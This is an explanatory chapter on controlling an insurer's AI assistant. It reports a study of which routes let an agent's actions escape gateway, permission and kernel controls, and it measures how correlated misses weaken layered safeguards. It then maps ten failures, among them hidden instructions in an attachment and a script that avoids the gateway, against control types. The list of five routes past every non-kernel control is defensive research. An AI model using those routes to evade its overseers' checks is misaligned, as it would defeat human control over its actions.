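The insurer's five attempts come from failures it has already imagined. In *guardscope*, Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) start instead from the routes an agent can take to act. They list 15, including calling a tool over the web, starting another program, opening a network connection directly and handing a job to a scheduler. They then work out which routes pass each of eight placements for a control, one of which is having no control.

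The deepest placement is in the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles programs' requests to open files and network connections.

| Placement | Routes checked | Routes blocked | What the control can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| No control | 0 | 0 | Nothing |
| Basic gateway | 1 | 0 | Contents of tool calls sent through it |
| Gateway, with direct internet access blocked | 1 | 1 | The same |
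| The same, with local tools also behind the gateway | 3 | 1 | The same |
| The agent software's own permissions | 5 | 0 | Tool, details and session |
| Permissions plus a basic gateway | 5 | 0 | Both of the above |
| Rule engine inside the agent software | 5 | 0 | Details of the call |
| Kernel | 13 | 0 | Files, addresses and process history |

These counts come from analysing the designs and leave out routes where the answer depends on how a firm sets up its system. Five routes escape every placement below the kernel:

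- A tool's code opens a file or connection itself.
- The agent's code contacts another program on the same machine, which acts for it or passes the request on.
- The agent gives a job to a scheduler or background service.
- A process keeps running after the tool call that started it has ended.
- A tool server sends a request back to the agent.

Combining a gateway with permissions doesn't help here because these routes bypass both. The insurer's altered package is similar because it runs inside the harness and can open a file of passwords without making a tool call.

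A kernel-level control could detect the package opening that file. But it records only that a program opened a file or contacted an address, not which customer or tool call was involved, so it can't distinguish a duplicate refund from a proper one. It also records activity by unrelated programs on the same machine.

Toyoda and colleagues then measured real controls with their software, also called guardscope. It replayed 15 fixed actions through an agent's harness, with no language model involved, so every run was the same. Before each run, it attempted an action the control had to refuse, and continued only if the control refused it and recorded the refusal. Without this check, a control that hadn't finished starting would have looked like one the agent had bypassed.

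A separate sensor recorded what happened in the kernel. The software compared the sensor's records with the control's own and accepted a recorded denial only if the sensor showed no sign that the action had taken effect.

Between them, Microsoft's gateway and the harness's own permissions checked all seven tool calls against policy. No policy check covered the other eight actions, which included writing files, starting programs and reading credentials. In a different set-up, where the network blocked direct connections, the sensor confirmed that two of these eight actions had failed.

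The kernel-level control covered much less than it could have according to the design analysis. *ActPlane* (2026) presents a control that follows an action's effects however the agent caused them, but in these runs the control checked only seven of the 15 actions, missing all seven tool calls and one outgoing network message. A kernel-level control can check only the operations its developers have connected it to.

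ActPlane checked seven of the eight actions that the gateway and permissions had missed. The eighth was the network message, which blocking direct connections should stop. All three measures together would probably have covered the whole set, but Toyoda and colleagues didn't run that combination.

The 15 actions used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the table is based on analysis alone. The researchers drew up the list of routes with help from AI models, and it may be incomplete. "Checked" means only that an action reached a control. The control may still have a bad rule or make the wrong decision, and guardscope doesn't measure how often that happens.

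### When two controls miss the same thing

At its middle setting, the insurer's filter misses 25 of 500 harmful requests a month. Suppose the insurer adds a second control that catches 90 per cent of harmful requests. If the two controls' errors are unrelated, an average of 2.5 of the 25 that the filter missed will get past both. If the second control misses everything the filter misses, all 25 will, even though it still catches 450 of the 500.

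*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* observes that people routinely recommend layers without saying what each is worth. The usual calculation multiplies the miss rates, which is valid only if the errors are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula:

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m_1 m_2 + \rho\, d_1 d_2, \qquad d_i = \sqrt{m_i - m_i^2}$$

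$m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two miss rates, $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the standard deviations calculated from them, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the misses. For the insurer, $m_1 = 0.05$ and $m_2 = 0.10$. If the correlation is zero, 2.5 harmful requests get past both controls. If it is 0.3, about 12 do. At about 0.69, the highest correlation these rates allow, all 25 do.

Yang measured such overlaps on 560 agent actions that a control should have blocked. The controls were four AI judges and a set of 174 rules that match patterns in text.

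| Pair | Missed by each alone | Predicted if independent | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The rules were less accurate than the second judge but added more protection. Yang also tried an expanded set of rules, which missed about a fifth fewer actions when tested alone but caught no more of the actions that got past any three of the judges. A control's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much protection it will add. The insurer should test a new control on the requests that its existing controls miss.

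An independent control can still perform poorly. The rules missed 53 per cent of one collection of actions, most of which involved cloud systems the rules weren't written for. No one in Yang's study adapted attacks to the controls, as a real attacker might.

The results also depend on what counts as a catch. One judge often referred actions to a person. Its miss rate was 1.4 per cent if a referral counted as a catch and 9.8 per cent if it didn't. The lower figure applies only to a firm that has someone to review the referrals.

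The second control also adds false alarms. If it wrongly flags 2 per cent of harmless requests and its errors are independent of the filter's, the insurer's false alarms rise from 1,990 to about 3,940 a month. Alotaibi and Ahmed found that estimates based on testing safeguards separately understated both the attacks that got through the combined system and the harmless requests it refused.

### Ten failures against six groups of controls

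The insurer can now fill in a table for its ten failures. "Prevents" means a correctly configured control stops the failure as described. "Reduces" means the control makes the failure rarer or less damaging. "Cannot see" means the control lacks the information to recognise the failure. The table credits governance only with its direct effects, because people also choose and configure the other five groups of controls.

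| Failure | Filters | Identity | Data | Infrastructure | Action checks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threatening letter | reduces | cannot see | cannot see | cannot see | reduces | cannot see |
| Misstated refund rule | reduces | cannot see | reduces | cannot see | cannot see | reduces |
| Hidden instructions in an attachment | reduces | reduces | prevents | cannot see | prevents | cannot see |
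| Request for a former husband's record | cannot see | prevents | prevents | cannot see | reduces | cannot see |
| File pasted into an outside chatbot | cannot see | reduces | reduces | reduces | cannot see | reduces |
| Stolen token | cannot see | prevents | reduces | reduces | cannot see | cannot see |
| Repeated refunds | cannot see | reduces | cannot see | cannot see | prevents | cannot see |
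| Altered software package | cannot see | reduces | cannot see | reduces | cannot see | cannot see |
| Script that avoids the gateway | cannot see | cannot see | cannot see | prevents | cannot see | cannot see |
| Unreported breach | cannot see | cannot see | cannot see | cannot see | cannot see | reduces |

Filters prevent none of the ten failures but reduce three. The insurer still needs them because they are its main protection against the threatening letter and one of its few protections against the misstated rule.

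Some marks depend on the design. The data controls prevent the attachment attack only if the assistant reads attachments in a session without customer records. The action checks prevent it only if the mail service refuses addresses that aren't in the customer's record. A filter that received the full payment history might detect some repeated refunds, so "cannot see" is slightly too strong there.

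The five staged attempts test the five failures that have at least one control marked "prevents". Where a failure has two such controls, the insurer should test each one in a test copy with the other switched off. Otherwise one control could be broken for months without anyone noticing, because the other still works.

### Choosing the next control

Some harm would get through even if every mark in the table were correct. Suppose a customer has two policies that each cost $140 a month, and the assistant mistakes the two charges for a duplicate and refunds one. The controls would allow the refund because the token is valid, the payment is real, the amount is below the limit and this is the first refund on the claim.

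Approved users can also do harm without exceeding their permissions. The employee who sells jewellery owners' addresses could still do so with a daily limit on the files she opens.

To decide what to add next, the insurer can estimate each candidate's monthly value:

$$V = n \times H \times s - c$$

Here $n$ is the number of incidents per month that get past the current controls, $H$ is the average harm per incident, $s$ is the share of that harm the new control would stop, and $c$ is the new control's monthly cost. The following figures are invented.

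| Candidate | Harm now, per month | Harm it would stop | Cost per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI model to judge customers' messages | 25 missed requests at $100: $2,500 | About $1,300 | About $2,900 |
| Rule that a refund needs two charges for the same policy and month | 30 mistaken refunds at $140: $4,200 | $3,500 | $350 |
| Alert when an employee opens many files without a case | One $300,000 theft in ten years: $2,500 | $1,500 | $400 |

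The refund rule is the best choice on these figures, and it needs no AI. The second model costs more than it saves. Its misses have a correlation of 0.3 with the filter's, so it stops about 13 of the 25 requests. It also raises some 1,950 extra false alarms, which take up nearly 98 hours of staff time and cost about $2,900 at $30 an hour. Even if its errors were independent of the filter's, it would prevent only $2,250 of harm.

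Estimates for rare events are much less certain. If the theft happens once in 40 years instead of once in ten, the alert saves $375 a month and no longer covers its cost. An average also doesn't show the size of a single loss, and a small insurer might not be able to absorb $300,000.

NIST's catalogue requires a senior official at a US federal agency to explicitly accept the remaining risk before a system goes into operation. At the insurer, the assistant's owner makes that decision. She should also consider harm that never appears in the insurer's accounts, such as a burglary at a customer's house or a witness too frightened to testify.
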